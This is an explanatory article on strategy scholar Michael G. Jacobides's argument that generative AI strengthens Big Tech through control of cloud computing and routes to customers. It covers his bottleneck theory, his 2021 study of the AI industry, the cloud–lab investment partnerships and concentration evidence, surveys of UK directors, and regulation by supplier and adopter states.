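# Michael G. Jacobides on Big Tech's power over generative AI

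## Before 2023: bottlenecks, ecosystems and the 2021 study of the AI industry

Michael G. Jacobides is a professor of strategy at London Business School who studies how industries divide work and profit among firms. Since 2023 he has argued that generative AI tends to strengthen Big Tech, by which he means mainly Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He reasons that these companies own the computing infrastructure and the routes to customers. He also argues that regulation will help decide who profits.

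Jacobides has made this case piecemeal. His publication list, *Research*, runs to January 2026, and most of its titles on generative AI concern how ordinary companies can benefit from the technology. The theory behind the case and the study of the AI industry he published in 2021 both predate generative AI.

London Business School's profile *Michael G Jacobides*, current in August 2026, lists him as holder of the Sir Donald Gordon chair in Entrepreneurship and Innovation, Lead Advisor at Evolution Ltd and Academic Advisor to the Henderson Institute, the research arm of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The institute's own profile, *Michael G. Jacobides*, describes Evolution as a boutique consultancy. Jacobides may no longer be chief adviser on the digital economy at the Hellenic Competition Commission, Greece's competition regulator. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Michael G. Jacobides*,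 listed the post as unpaid in February 2026, and the interviews page on his website, *Thoughts about the world & Media*, still gave him the title in April, but the site's contact page omitted it in June. The two advisory roles that are clearly current are with firms that sell strategic advice, and BCG supplied much of the evidence for the 2021 study.

### The layers of the industry

Generative AI reaches customers through layers of suppliers called the AI stack. The bottom layer is chips, where Nvidia leads and AMD competes. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft put the chips into data centres and rent out the computing power, or compute. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that compute to train foundation models, which a developer trains once at great cost and then adapts to many uses. Application firms such as Salesforce and Workday build these large models into products for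 particular jobs. Google works in all four layers. It designs AI chips, rents out compute, trains the Gemini models and puts them into Search and Gmail.

Each layer complements the others, meaning it makes them more valuable. A model is worth little without compute to run it, and demand for compute grows with the number of useful applications. The customer pays one price at the top layer, and the firms in all the layers have to divide it.

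### Who takes the profit

Jacobides has spent much of his career studying how such divisions come about. Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier (2006), in *Benefiting from innovation*, wrote about the role of "industry architectures" in creating and capturing value. Jacobides (2018), in *Statement for Promotional Review*, looked back on that work and defined an industry architecture as the rules, roles and relationships that govern the division of labour in a sector. These determine "who does what", and so shape "who takes what".

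The 2006 paper revised a theory by the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that inventors often lose the profit from an invention to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as factories or sales networks. One remedy is to buy those assets, but Jacobides and his co-authors proposed that a firm could instead encourage many competing suppliers of complements while remaining the one part of the industry that nobody can easily replace. The firm then becomes the industry's bottleneck and gains from work that other firms do and pay for.

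As an invented example, suppose a customer will pay up to 100 for a service that passes through the four layers, and each layer has costs of 10. Total costs are 40, which leaves 60 to divide. Chips, models and applications each have several equally good suppliers, who undercut one another until they only cover their costs. The cloud layer has a single provider, which can charge 70 for its part and keep the whole 60 as profit.

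If an equal second cloud enters and competes on price, the charge for the cloud layer falls to 10. Competition forces the model and application firms to pass the saving on, so they gain nothing and the customer pays 40. The last column of the table also assumes that moving from the first cloud to the second costs 15.

| What each layer charges for its own part | One cloud | Two equal clouds | Two clouds, moving costs 15 |
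|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cloud | 70 | 10 | 25 |
| Foundation model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Application | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Price to the customer | 100 | 40 | 55 |
| Profit of the first cloud | 60 | 0 | 15 |

If moving costs customers 15, the first cloud can charge up to 15 more than its rival before anyone leaves. Economists call this lock-in, and it lets a firm keep part of a bottleneck's profit even after competitors appear.

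The result also depends on the other layers staying competitive. If only one company could make a good enough model when the second cloud arrived, that company would take the 60 and the customer would save nothing. If the cloud and model layers each had only one firm, the two firms would have to bargain, and the theory gives no figure for the outcome.

Personal computers are the standard real-world example. MacDuffie and Jacobides, in *How to Drive Value Your Way*, describe how value moved within a few years from the manufacturers that assembled and marketed the machines to Microsoft, which owned the operating system, and Intel, which owned the microprocessor. Jacobides and Tae (2015), in *Kingpins, Bottlenecks, and Value Dynamics Along a Sector*, tested the idea on data from the whole US computer industry. They found that segments with "kingpins", firms with outsized market value and a disproportionate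 role in research and development, held a larger share of the industry's total market value. They call this evidence, which is correlational, exploratory. They also found that concentration of sales did not always predict a segment's share of value, which is a reason for caution about inferring cloud providers' profits from their market shares alone.

Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015), in *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs*, studied the car industry from 1997 to 2007, when carmakers themselves led an attempt to reorganise it on the model of the computer industry, even though computer manufacturers had lost control of theirs. The carmakers outsourced a great deal but kept control. In his 2018 statement Jacobides attributed this to their hold on the certification of quality and their ability to stand out to the final buyer. A firm can therefore hold a bottleneck by being the name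 customers trust, as well as by controlling a component. The part of his later argument about "routes to customers" rests on this idea.

The last piece of the theory is the business ecosystem, a group of independent firms whose products must work together to be useful to the customer. In *Towards a theory of ecosystems*, Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer (2018) asked when such groups form in place of ordinary markets or supply chains. Their answer starts with modularity, which lets different firms make the parts separately so long as the parts connect in agreed ways. A central firm, or orchestrator, may set the standards, but it does not manage the other firms, which design and price their own parts. Android is one of their examples, since phone owners choose which apps to buy and from whom.

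Modularity alone would only produce a market. They argue that an ecosystem is tied together by investment that members cannot easily use elsewhere. For example, a software firm that has rebuilt its product around one cloud provider's tools is formally independent, but it would lose part of its investment by leaving.

### The 2021 study of AI

Jacobides, Stefano Brusoni of ETH Zurich and François Candelon of BCG applied these ideas to AI in *The evolutionary dynamics of the artificial intelligence ecosystem*, published in *Strategy Science* in 2021. They drew on 37 semi-structured interviews with executives at AI firms and at GAMMA, BCG's specialist AI arm, a review of 30 GAMMA projects, and a survey of more than 3,000 firms by BCG and the *MIT Sloan Management Review*. They also used published counts of research papers, investments and academic hires.

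This is decent evidence on how firms divide the work but much weaker evidence on profit. In a footnote on cloud computing, the authors concede that they "do not have details of either market power or margin". BCG also sells AI projects, so its clients and staff are not a neutral sample of the industry.

The authors divided the industry into three activities. Enablement covers the management of data and physical infrastructure such as chips and data centres. Production means building AI with platforms and libraries of ready-made code, such as Google's TensorFlow. Consumption means using the result in a product or business process. They thought the link between production and consumption was unusual among important technologies, because people who use an AI product generate data that can improve it, while running a steam engine did not improve its output.

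They then sorted firms by how they obtain AI and what they do with it. "AI giants" such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba make most of their own AI, which they both use and sell. "AI-powered operators" such as Uber, Spotify and Walmart combine their own work with services they buy, and don't sell the result. "AI creators" such as Accern, which sells a platform to financial firms, adapt the giants' basic tools for particular clients. Traders and integrators resell or install AI without improving it. "AI takers", often traditional companies or start-ups without the money to develop their own AI, buy nearly all of it.

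The central finding is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft benefit from AI both as users and as suppliers of computing power. Amazon uses AI to target customers, Google to improve search and Microsoft to improve its software, so each has reason to pay for research whether or not anyone else buys the results. They also rent out computing power, so they gain when other firms adopt AI. BCG estimated that AI created $5.7 billion of demand for cloud servers and platforms in 2020, and expected this to grow by 43% a year for three years, to nearly $17 billion in 2023. A single large data centre cost between $1 billion and $3 billion at the time, which kept most potential rivals out.

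This explains why Google let academics use TensorFlow free of charge, while selling an enterprise version to companies. In return, Google got improvements to the software, a supply of programmers who knew its tools, and more demand for its computing services.

Jacobides and colleagues argued that governments had a better reason to step in than to subsidise AI, which was to stop too much power passing from states to firms. Big Tech was already paying for AI, they wrote, since these firms "hold the processing-power bottleneck". This was their answer to the common economic argument that governments should subsidise a technology with very broad uses because its benefits spread too widely for private investors to recover their costs. Research was also shifting towards these firms. Google had by far the most papers at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2019, and between 2014 and 2018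 Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 23 tenured or tenure-track professors, Amazon 17 and Microsoft 12.

More than half the companies in the BCG survey were deploying AI, but only 11% reported significant financial benefits. The figure was 21% among those that had invested in infrastructure, talent and strategy, and 73% among those that had also reorganised work so that people and machines learned from each other. These figures rely on executives' own reports, and companies that are good at reorganising are probably good at other things too, so the reorganisation may not explain the whole difference.

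Jacobides and his co-authors relied heavily on a 2020 study by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson of job postings and résumés, which supports the same conclusion. In industries that employed one standard deviation more AI workers, sales rose by 17.3% among the largest firms, 4.3% among the middle third and not at all among the smallest. Jacobides and his co-authors expected the gap to last, with weaker firms losing market share instead of catching up. They also acknowledged that the firms that invest most in AI tend to have the richest customer data, which may explain some of the growth in sales.

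Despite its emphasis on bottlenecks, the study is cautious about Big Tech's reach. Jacobides and his co-authors found no firm that could clearly gain from entering every line of business where AI is useful, because knowledge of a particular trade matters as much as the model. They cited Facebook's disappointing dating service as an example. They also thought AI might come to need more specialisation by industry, which could move power away from Big Tech. Newcomers were plentiful, with more than 2,200 venture deals worth $27 billion in 2019. One newcomer, the data company Snowflake, had beaten Amazon in an important product.

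Yet in the same paper the authors also refer to "quasi-insurmountable obstacles to competition". The two statements are consistent only if most newcomers either supply complements to the giants rather than challenge them, or sell themselves to the giants before they can mount a challenge. The authors believed roughly that, but they had no systematic data on acquisitions and said a study of them would be useful.

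Google's founders wrote in 1998 that advertising gave search engines mixed incentives, but later built an advertising business. Jacobides and his co-authors treat this as a commercial choice that loose rules on personal data made possible, and they doubt that the technology required it. Their comparison of countries also shows that the same technology had produced different divisions of labour under different rules. China's government assigned fields to particular companies in 2017, giving self-driving cars to Baidu and medical imaging to Tencent, while American firms largely set their own course.

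### What the study could not foresee

The paper came out more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and some of it has aged well. It cited an estimate that training a single language model cost $10 million. It also suggested that a few firms might soon do all such training while many others adapted the models to particular uses, which roughly describes the market for foundation models.

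In 2021, Jacobides and his co-authors did not foresee which companies would train the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit easily into their scheme, because they make leading models and sell them widely but have relied on the giants for compute, under partnerships whose terms became important from 2023. ChatGPT also gave OpenAI, a young company, direct access to a mass public, one of the two assets that Jacobides's argument assigns to Big Tech. The challenge to the cloud that he and his co-authors discussed at most length came from telecoms companies and device makers that wanted to run AI on phones, cameras and sensors.

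Jacobides stated his thesis more firmly in an outlook for 2023, which Speakers Associates' *Michael G Jacobides* (2026) reproduces. He cited the 2021 paper for the statement that "Big Tech dominates AI" and expected the giants to move into the markets of business software suppliers such as SAP and Oracle. The 2021 paper was more cautious about new lines of business. He also distinguished true gatekeepers such as Apple, which hold their users captive, from companies such as Uber, whose drivers and passengers readily use competitors too. The 2021 study had not measured how easily customers could change cloud provider or model, so it could not show which type the AI giants would resemble.

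## 2023 to 2024: scale, bundling and the first partnerships with AI labs

By the start of 2024, Jacobides was describing lock-in as one of Big Tech's aims in generative AI. In *Thoughts and themes for 2024*, a long new-year letter on his consultancy's website, Jacobides (2024) expected the technology to follow the path of earlier AI and widen the gap between strong and weak companies. He thought it might help a few start-ups compete but probably wouldn't "democratize economic activity". Only a short passage of the letter deals directly with Big Tech's power over generative AI.

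The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a review of foundation models in May 2023 and published its first report that September. Jacobides thought regulators were right to worry, "given the massive scale needed to win in these activities". He doesn't give figures or spell out why scale matters, but a developer pays for training before it earns anything, so only a company with a lot of cash or rich backers can try.

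He then describes how Microsoft and other large firms had moved quickly to build generative AI into products they already sold, "to add value and lock in users". Microsoft's Copilot, for example, puts a language model inside its office software. A company that already pays for the software can add the assistant without looking for a new supplier, and it may find it harder to leave once its staff rely on the two together.

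Jacobides wrote that Big Tech firms were looking for ways to enter new areas, capture new sources of profit and defend old ones. He offered no data on how hard customers find it to leave. In his letter, he also warned against assuming that money and reach are enough. Big Tech had recently bet heavily on the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds, but users did not share the excitement.

### Who keeps the gains

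The letter is more rigorous on profit. The consultancy McKinsey had published a forecast that the press widely reported as $4.4 trillion a year in extra corporate profits. Jacobides could not see how McKinsey had reached that figure, so he emailed the lead author and the head of McKinsey's research institute. By his account of the reply, the team had listed uses of AI, estimated the labour costs each would save, added an amount for better quality and multiplied by the size of the market. This method estimates the value of the technology, which need not go to shareholders.

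Jacobides concluded that companies will soon compete away the gains from any technology open to all, "in the absence of massive competition distortions". For example, if AI cuts every insurer's cost of handling a claim by $10, an insurer that keeps the $10 will lose customers to one that passes on $5, which will lose them to one that passes on $9. Prices will fall by about $10, and profits will end up where they started. Jacobides expected AI's main effect to be lower profits, with larger differences between firms.

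The exception matters more than the rule for Big Tech. If the insurers all depend on one supplier that they cannot replace, the supplier can raise its price and take the $10 itself. Jacobides does not state this link in the letter, but his expectation of thin gains for most adopters and large ones for the owner of a bottleneck depends on it. The weak point is the word "soon", because companies adopt at very different speeds, as his 2021 study found, and the early ones may earn extra profits for years. His ties to BCG, a competitor of McKinsey, are relevant here, though the economic argument does not depend on them.

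### The theory of ecosystem harm

Jacobides thinks competition law is badly equipped to deal with such power. To stop a merger, an authority needs a "theory of harm", an account of how the deal would damage competition, and the authority normally examines one market at a time. He wants a new "theory of ecosystem harm" for firms whose power comes from linking several markets.

*Externalities and complementarities in platforms and ecosystems* (Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer, 2023) provides much of the groundwork by describing two ways a business ecosystem can fail. In a functional failure, the members together produce less value for the customer than they could. In a distributional failure, some members receive less than their contribution warrants, often because the orchestrator takes too much. A distributional failure can lead to a functional one, because suppliers who expect to lose their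 gains will invest less, and the customer then gets a worse product.

An orchestrator can promote its own services above those of other members, or use the data it collects from everyone to make them more dependent on it. The paper cites as an example Sokol and Zhu's work on Apple, which barred apps from many uses of personal data unless users agreed, but exempted its own services. Sokol and Zhu argue that this pushed developers from free, advertising-funded apps towards paid ones sold through Apple, which made it costlier for users to switch to another phone system. A regulator who looked only at privacy might approve of the change. The paper adds that a firm selling a connected bundle of its own products gains power over outside suppliers as well as users, and the worry about Copilot is a specific case of this.

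The paper is conceptual and uses no data. Its idea of a fair share is also hard to apply. In the invented example of a service that four layers sell for 100 at a cost of 40, removing any one layer destroys the service, so each layer's owner can claim to have contributed the whole surplus of 60. The four claims add up to 240, and the principle of proportionality doesn't determine how to divide the 60. Jacobides and colleagues also address an older objection, which they attribute to Petit and Teece among others, that competition will erode such power if governments don't intervene. They reply that this view suits Big Tech and that abuse needs a direct response.

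Jacobides's letter cites two merger cases from 2023 as signs of regulators' progress. In the first, he wrote, the CMA challenged Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision partly on ecosystem grounds, then fell back on ordinary arguments about market power. He speculated that the CMA "perhaps" doubted the ecosystem theory would survive in court. His paper with Cennamo and Gawer, published in November 2023, describes the deal as blocked. This was already out of date, because the CMA had prohibited the original deal in April but cleared a restructured one in October.

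The second case was Booking's attempt to buy eTraveli, which sells flights online. Jacobides wrote that the EU had blocked it "on the grounds of ecosystem dominance". The official ground, given in the European Commission's *Mergers* (2023), was the narrower one that the deal would have strengthened Booking's dominant position among online travel agencies for hotels. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The EC Prohibits the Booking/eTraveli Merger* describes the ecosystem's role in the Commission's argument, which was that a wider range of travel services would reinforce Booking's position in hotels. eTraveli did not itself compete in hotels, and the law firm Macfarlanes' *Booking/eTraveli* recounts that the CMA had cleared the same deal a year earlier.

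The EU's General Court (2026) has since upheld the prohibition. According to PYMNTS, a news site, the judges also rejected Booking's complaint that the Commission had used the wrong legal standard. So courts can uphold a decision that uses ecosystem reasoning, at least when the authority ties that reasoning to dominance in a conventional market. This falls short of what Jacobides asked for, though after the Activision case he seemed to expect even less.

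### What the cloud providers and the labs agreed

The letter comes closest to discussing the AI partnerships in a passage on innovation in general, where Jacobides describes incumbents that buy newcomers, ally with them or build ecosystems around them before the newcomers can displace anyone. His evidence comes from electric vehicles and mobility services. He does not discuss Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, or Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, but these partnerships fit the pattern well.

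The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the five companies to hand over documents in January 2024. A year later, its staff reported their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The table gives the original terms as far as they were public, though several changed as the partnerships were revised.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
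|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Lab's reported commitment to buy cloud services | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the second $4 billion invested | At least $3 billion |
| Choice of cloud | Microsoft was the exclusive provider | Amazon was the primary provider | Not exclusive |
| Financial claim on the lab | Share of profit, reportedly capped at $92 billion | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |

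Much of the money went back to the cloud providers that invested it. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend more with Google than Google had invested, and its first spending commitment to Amazon equalled Amazon's first $4 billion investment. The FTC's staff observed that the cloud providers were, to a large extent, investing by supplying computing power. One provider wrote internally that it ran little risk, since it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner failed.

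Exclusivity comes closest to creating a bottleneck in Jacobides's sense. OpenAI named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023, so OpenAI could not move its work to a cheaper cloud. This made Microsoft irreplaceable for OpenAI, but not for the industry. Anthropic had two cloud providers among its investors and could, at least in principle, use the competition between them to negotiate better terms.

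Spending commitments are a weaker tie. Anthropic reportedly had to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. A rival's discount was worth little on spending up to that amount, because Anthropic owed Amazon the money anyway, but Anthropic could spend anything beyond it with other providers.

Technical ties can outlast a contract. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips only through its own cloud, and the software used to program them does not work with other makers' chips. A lab that builds its training around Trainium would have to rewrite part of its code to leave. OpenAI's published code suggests that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the 2019 agreement. Such technical work is the kind of investment that, in Jacobides's theory, ecosystem members cannot easily use elsewhere.

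The cloud providers' rights to the labs' information and technology made the labs easier to replace. More than one partnership gave the provider access to core technology, in some cases with the right to test or commercialise it. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Because the FTC had to protect confidential information, it is often unclear which company was involved. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work.

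Jacobides's 2006 paper recommended that firms make themselves hard to replace and keep the suppliers of complements replaceable. The cloud providers also kept AI labs replaceable by offering many models side by side. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 in May 2024. At least one partnership also barred the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before it was available on the partner's cloud, which limited the lab's ability to win customers directly.

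The financial stakes do not create a bottleneck, but they protect the cloud provider that holds them if leading models become scarcer than computing power. Profit would then move from the provider to the lab, and the provider would get some of it back as a shareholder.

The labs had reason to sign because they got computing power during a shortage and, in some cases, discounts well above those the providers advertised. In 2023 one provider admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. That supports the idea of a bottleneck, but it does not show that the cloud providers controlled it. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that the main constraint was the supply of chips, which suggests that Nvidia and its manufacturers had at least as much control.

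The FTC's staff stressed that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further in the FTC's announcement, saying that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The CMA had investigated both of Anthropic's partnerships in 2024 and closed the cases. No authority had yet tested Jacobides's idea of ecosystem harm on an AI partnership.

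### How concentrated was the industry?

The economic case for his first step, scale, predates his letter. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one producer can serve it more cheaply than several. If a hypothetical model cost $100 million to train and 1 cent to run for each answer, a company selling 1 billion answers would have to charge 11 cents each to cover its costs, while one selling 100 billion would have to charge only 1.1 cents. Limited supplies of data, talent and computing power add to the leader's advantage. Vipra and Korinek expected fierce competition among models behind the frontier, where free ones were plentiful.

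They see a natural monopoly in models, whereas Jacobides sees the bottleneck mainly in the cloud. If a single lab had won, it would have been harder to replace than any one of three cloud providers, and by his own theory it could have claimed much of the profit. Their paper helps his case chiefly because every company at the frontier in 2023 had links to Big Tech through ownership or investment. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, receives funding from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, so the paper's conclusion ran against the interests of its publisher's funders.

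Two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, provide more direct support. In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held nearly three-quarters of the global cloud market. In 2023 large technology companies also provided 33% of the capital raised by AI firms and 67% of the funding for generative AI start-ups. They call cloud computing one of the main bottlenecks in the supply chain, which they attribute to high fixed costs, fees for moving data out and software that works with only one provider.

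These shares are large, but they don't measure profit. The cloud figure covers all cloud computing, most of which may have nothing to do with AI, and three big providers can still undercut one another. The funding share probably overstates how much cash changed hands, since part of the money came back as cloud purchases. Gambacorta and Shreeti also put Nvidia's share of AI chips above 90% and its gross margin above 70%. Those figures are better evidence of a bottleneck than anything they report about the cloud, but Nvidia is not one of the three companies Jacobides usually focuses on.

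Their figures also fit poorly with his point about bundling. ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024, although Microsoft and Google had been offering rival assistants to their existing customers since 2023. Microsoft earned something from OpenAI's success through their partnership, but OpenAI had the customers.

Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, make the fullest case against a repeat of Big Tech's earlier dominance. They say three forces helped a few firms dominate search and social media. Services became more valuable as more people used them, user data improved them, and newcomers could not undercut a price of zero. They argue that generative AI mostly lacks all three. One person's use of a chatbot does little to make it more valuable to others, conversations are hard to turn into automatic improvements, and every answer costs money to produce. Significant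 running costs also weaken the argument that generative AI is a natural monopoly, because spreading the cost of training over more answers then lowers the total cost per answer by a smaller proportion.

They also show that rivals caught up. OpenAI's lead of early 2023 did not turn into a monopoly. More than 120 foundation models appeared between the CMA's first report in September 2023 and its update in April 2024. By the autumn of 2024, many models had matched or passed OpenAI's GPT-4 on a widely used exam of general knowledge. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, followed in January 2025 with a model that reportedly cost a tenth as much to train. The exam results deserve some caution because Asoni and colleagues acknowledge that almost all current models score highly on it, so it no longer separates the best from the rest.

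Three of the four authors work at Charles River Associates, a consultancy, and have advised Microsoft on investigations into its partnership with OpenAI and its hiring of staff from another lab, Inflection. The fourth, Chiara Farronato of Harvard, joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the research was complete. They disclose all this on the first page. These ties are a reason to look hardest at their favourable reading of partnerships, which rests mostly on argument. It is true that a lab that gets computing power at cost from an investor can do more training than a lab that raises the same sum elsewhere and pays market rates, but this doesn't establish what the first lab gives up in return.

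Their survey is more useful, though the sample is weak. They emailed a Harvard mailing list on April 29, 2025, and by early June 323 people, or 0.5% of recipients, had given usable answers. Among those who answered the question on models, 80% said their organisation used more than one, compared with 47% for cloud providers. This roughly fits Jacobides's theory, which would predict that customers move freely among models but stay with their cloud provider. It doesn't prove lock-in, since a company may use one cloud provider because it is satisfied.

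The competing models are also tied to Big Tech. Respondents most often combined ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini. Microsoft makes Copilot and Google makes Gemini, while Big Tech helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, and supplied them with computing power. The same three Big Tech companies can therefore earn money from the data centres even when all four models compete hard for users.

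Asoni and colleagues offer some evidence that labs can get computing power without the big three, which would count against Jacobides. Nvidia was supporting smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, and Elon Musk's lab xAI was building its own data centres. But Asoni and colleagues do not estimate how much of the computing power for AI these newcomers supplied, so it is hard to say how much pressure they put on the big three.

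## 2024 to 2025: the firms and countries that depend on AI suppliers

Most companies will buy generative AI rather than train their own large models. From 2024 Jacobides paid more attention to these buyers, and by 2025 he was applying similar reasoning to countries.

### What British directors expected

For *Assessing the expected impact of generative AI on the UK competitive landscape*, Jacobides and Ma (2024) worked with the Institute of Directors (IoD), a British body with about 20,000 members, to study the views of company directors. Between December 2023 and the spring of 2024 they collected 277 questionnaires and held 15 workshops with 101 people. They used the early workshops to form hypotheses, the survey to look for correlations, and later workshops to ask directors what might explain those correlations. The sample leaned towards small firms, and professional services made up the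 largest group, at about 22%. Public research money and London Business School paid for the work, with support from Jacobides's consultancy, Evolution.

Directors who thought pattern recognition was important to their success also tended to think that generative AI would matter greatly in their industry. They saw a greater threat from substitutes and a better chance to stand out. Jacobides and Ma report odds ratios of between 1.6 and 1.7 for these links, but their chart overstates them by presenting an odds ratio as if it meant "times as likely". If half of the other directors expected a big change, an odds ratio of 1.66 would imply that about 62% of those who valued pattern recognition did, making them 1.25 times as likely to expect it. The measure of "industry transformation" is also loose, because the question asked how important the use of generative AI would be within five years, and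 a technology can be important to every firm in an industry without changing their ranking.

In the survey, directors who regarded their company's own data as important were 63% more likely to believe that generative AI could make the company distinctive. The figure fell to 40% when Jacobides and Ma controlled for technical expertise and know-how gained through experience, neither of which made a significant difference. Large firms attached more importance to their data than small ones did, so if data makes AI profitable, the technology favours companies that are already large. Directors decided for themselves what counted as proprietary data.

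According to the study's summary, sectors "prone to market consolidation" will see the largest shifts, but Jacobides and Ma do not list those sectors. They map industries by ambition and barriers. Information and communication companies had high ambitions and low barriers, while health and education organizations had high ambitions and high barriers. About 48% of financial firms had adopted generative AI, compared with 70% to 80% in most other industries. These figures don't show which industries a few firms are likely to take over.

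Directors who were more enthusiastic about generative AI were not statistically more likely to expect higher total profits. Jacobides and Ma infer that directors hoped to take a larger share of existing profits from weaker competitors. This fits Jacobides's argument in his new-year letter that competition would erode the general gain. In the same study, the sectors that expected the most change also expected their total value to grow. Both findings can be true if customers keep most of the extra value.

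The study's main point for regulators is that a competitive market in AI models would not be enough. The CMA had examined concentration among the makers of foundation models and its effects on nearby markets such as cloud computing, search and office software. AI could also concentrate the market for insurance or legal advice, for example if only the largest firms had enough data to use it well. Jacobides and Ma therefore wanted guidance for each sector, more sharing of data where a few firms hold most of it, and a public body with clear responsibility for the whole problem. They also wanted the CMA to watch for Big Tech moving into more industries. In the Institute of Directors' press release on the study, Jacobides warned of regulators "staying too narrowly within their responsibilities".

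The research continued until 2026 and covered 531 UK directors. Evolution Ltd's *What Are Generative AI’s Competitive Implications?*, published in March 2026, summarises the results. Directors distinguished between AI helping a firm to stand out, AI displacing a firm and AI disrupting a whole industry. Their expectations differed widely even within the same sub-sector. These expectations changed little between 2024 and 2026, although AI models improved greatly.

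Such stability could mean that the directors judged well at the start or that they stopped looking. Expectations are decent evidence of what companies fear and where they will spend money, but they don't show who will gain market share or profit. Jacobides and Ma acknowledge that respondents willing to give up time for a long study may have been unusually keen on AI. Many saw a threat to their sector but thought their own firm would do well in it, and they can't all be right. A later study, which Evolution Ltd listed in September 2026, tracks 626 firms' websites from 2017 to 2025. This evidence is a little closer to behaviour, though websites still show how firms present themselves rather than what they earn.

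### How much the buyers can keep

In November 2024 Jacobides's consultancy, Evolution Ltd, published two papers arguing that companies should seek profit from the complements of AI. *How to Reap Value from (Generative) AI* said that hard evidence of benefits to whole organisations was scarce, despite striking results on single tasks. The title of *A Vehicle Is More Than Its Engine* compares AI to an engine, because a company that buys an engine still has to build the car.

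London Business School's *How disruptive will AI really be?*, an account of a later class by Jacobides, lists a company's own data, customer relationships and knowledge of the trade as the main complements to AI. Companies also have to change how they work. For example, factories gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they put small motors at each stage of production and reorganised the factory around them.

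*A Vehicle Is More Than Its Engine* calls it "a safe bet" that the creators of generative AI will benefit, even if most of the value comes from complements. It gives Big Tech's growing power as the reason.

A hypothetical example shows how both claims can be true. Many law firms use the same AI model, which costs 5 per case to supply and makes an ordinary firm's work worth 10 more to the client. One firm has an archive of past cases that raises the gain to 40.

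- If several equally good models compete, the price of a model is 5. The ordinary firms compete away their gain, so clients are better off by 5. The firm with the archive has to offer clients the same 5, pays 5 for the model and keeps 30.
- If only one model exists and its owner charges every firm the same price, the owner can raise it to 10. Clients lose their 5, but the firm with the archive still keeps 30.
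- If the owner can negotiate with each firm separately, it can demand part of the 30.

The archive therefore protects its owner well against a supplier that charges every customer the same prices, less well against one that bargains with each customer, and least well against one that starts selling legal advice itself. Directors answered a question in the IoD survey about a similar danger, that suppliers would bypass their company and go straight to its clients, and their answers correlated with how much the company relied on its own data. Advertising agencies face a related threat from their clients, who can use AI tools instead of an agency.

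So complements mainly limit the power of suppliers that sell only a model. Microsoft has many of its own, including its cloud and the office software in which many companies keep their documents. London Business School's *Why most leaders are still getting AI wrong*, which reports a conversation between Jacobides and the *Financial Times* columnist John Thornhill, describes large companies as under attack from lean start-ups below and Big Tech platforms above.

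A buyer's size may also matter less than the IoD study implied. A *Fortune* article of January 2025, which Evolution Ltd lists among its publications, reports that 46% of large companies had reached medium or high maturity with generative AI, compared with 28% of mid-sized ones. The article predicts that mid-sized companies will catch up, because layers of management slow the large ones down.

### Supplier states and adopter states

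Jacobides shifted his focus from companies to governments in *The Political Economy and Geopolitics of AI Regulation* (2025). He wrote it with Annabelle Gawer, who had already worked with him on business ecosystems, and Nikolaus Lang and David Zuluaga Martínez of BCG. They distinguish "supplier states", which seek global influence by producing generative AI, from "adopter states", the majority, which concentrate on using it.

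Supplier and adopter states have different reasons to regulate. A supplier state gains income and influence when its companies sell abroad, so it may tolerate their size. An adopter state gets little of that income and has more reason to care about prices and the freedom to change supplier. In Evolution Ltd's abstract of the paper, released in June 2025, Jacobides and his co-authors argue that this divide and Big Tech's lobbying together fragment the rules. They think this endangers contestability, the realistic chance for rivals to enter a market. In their account, poor regulation is one cause of Big Tech's power, and better regulation is the remedy.

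In an earlier article, *How CEOs Can Navigate the New Geopolitics of GenAI*, two of the co-authors and their colleagues (Lang, Zhukov et al., 2024) expected the United States and China to control supply, but also saw a small group of "GenAI middle powers" that might compete regionally or even globally. A middle power wants to sell some AI and has to buy the rest, so its interests fall between those of a supplier and an adopter.

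Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* takes a harder line, arguing that only the United States and China can build the full AI stack and that either can cut off everyone else with little warning. In one of its examples, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide because it would not build, in the time allowed, the controls needed to limit them to US citizens. This dependence differs from the kind Jacobides usually describes, because a hospital that escaped lock-in to Microsoft by moving to Amazon would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

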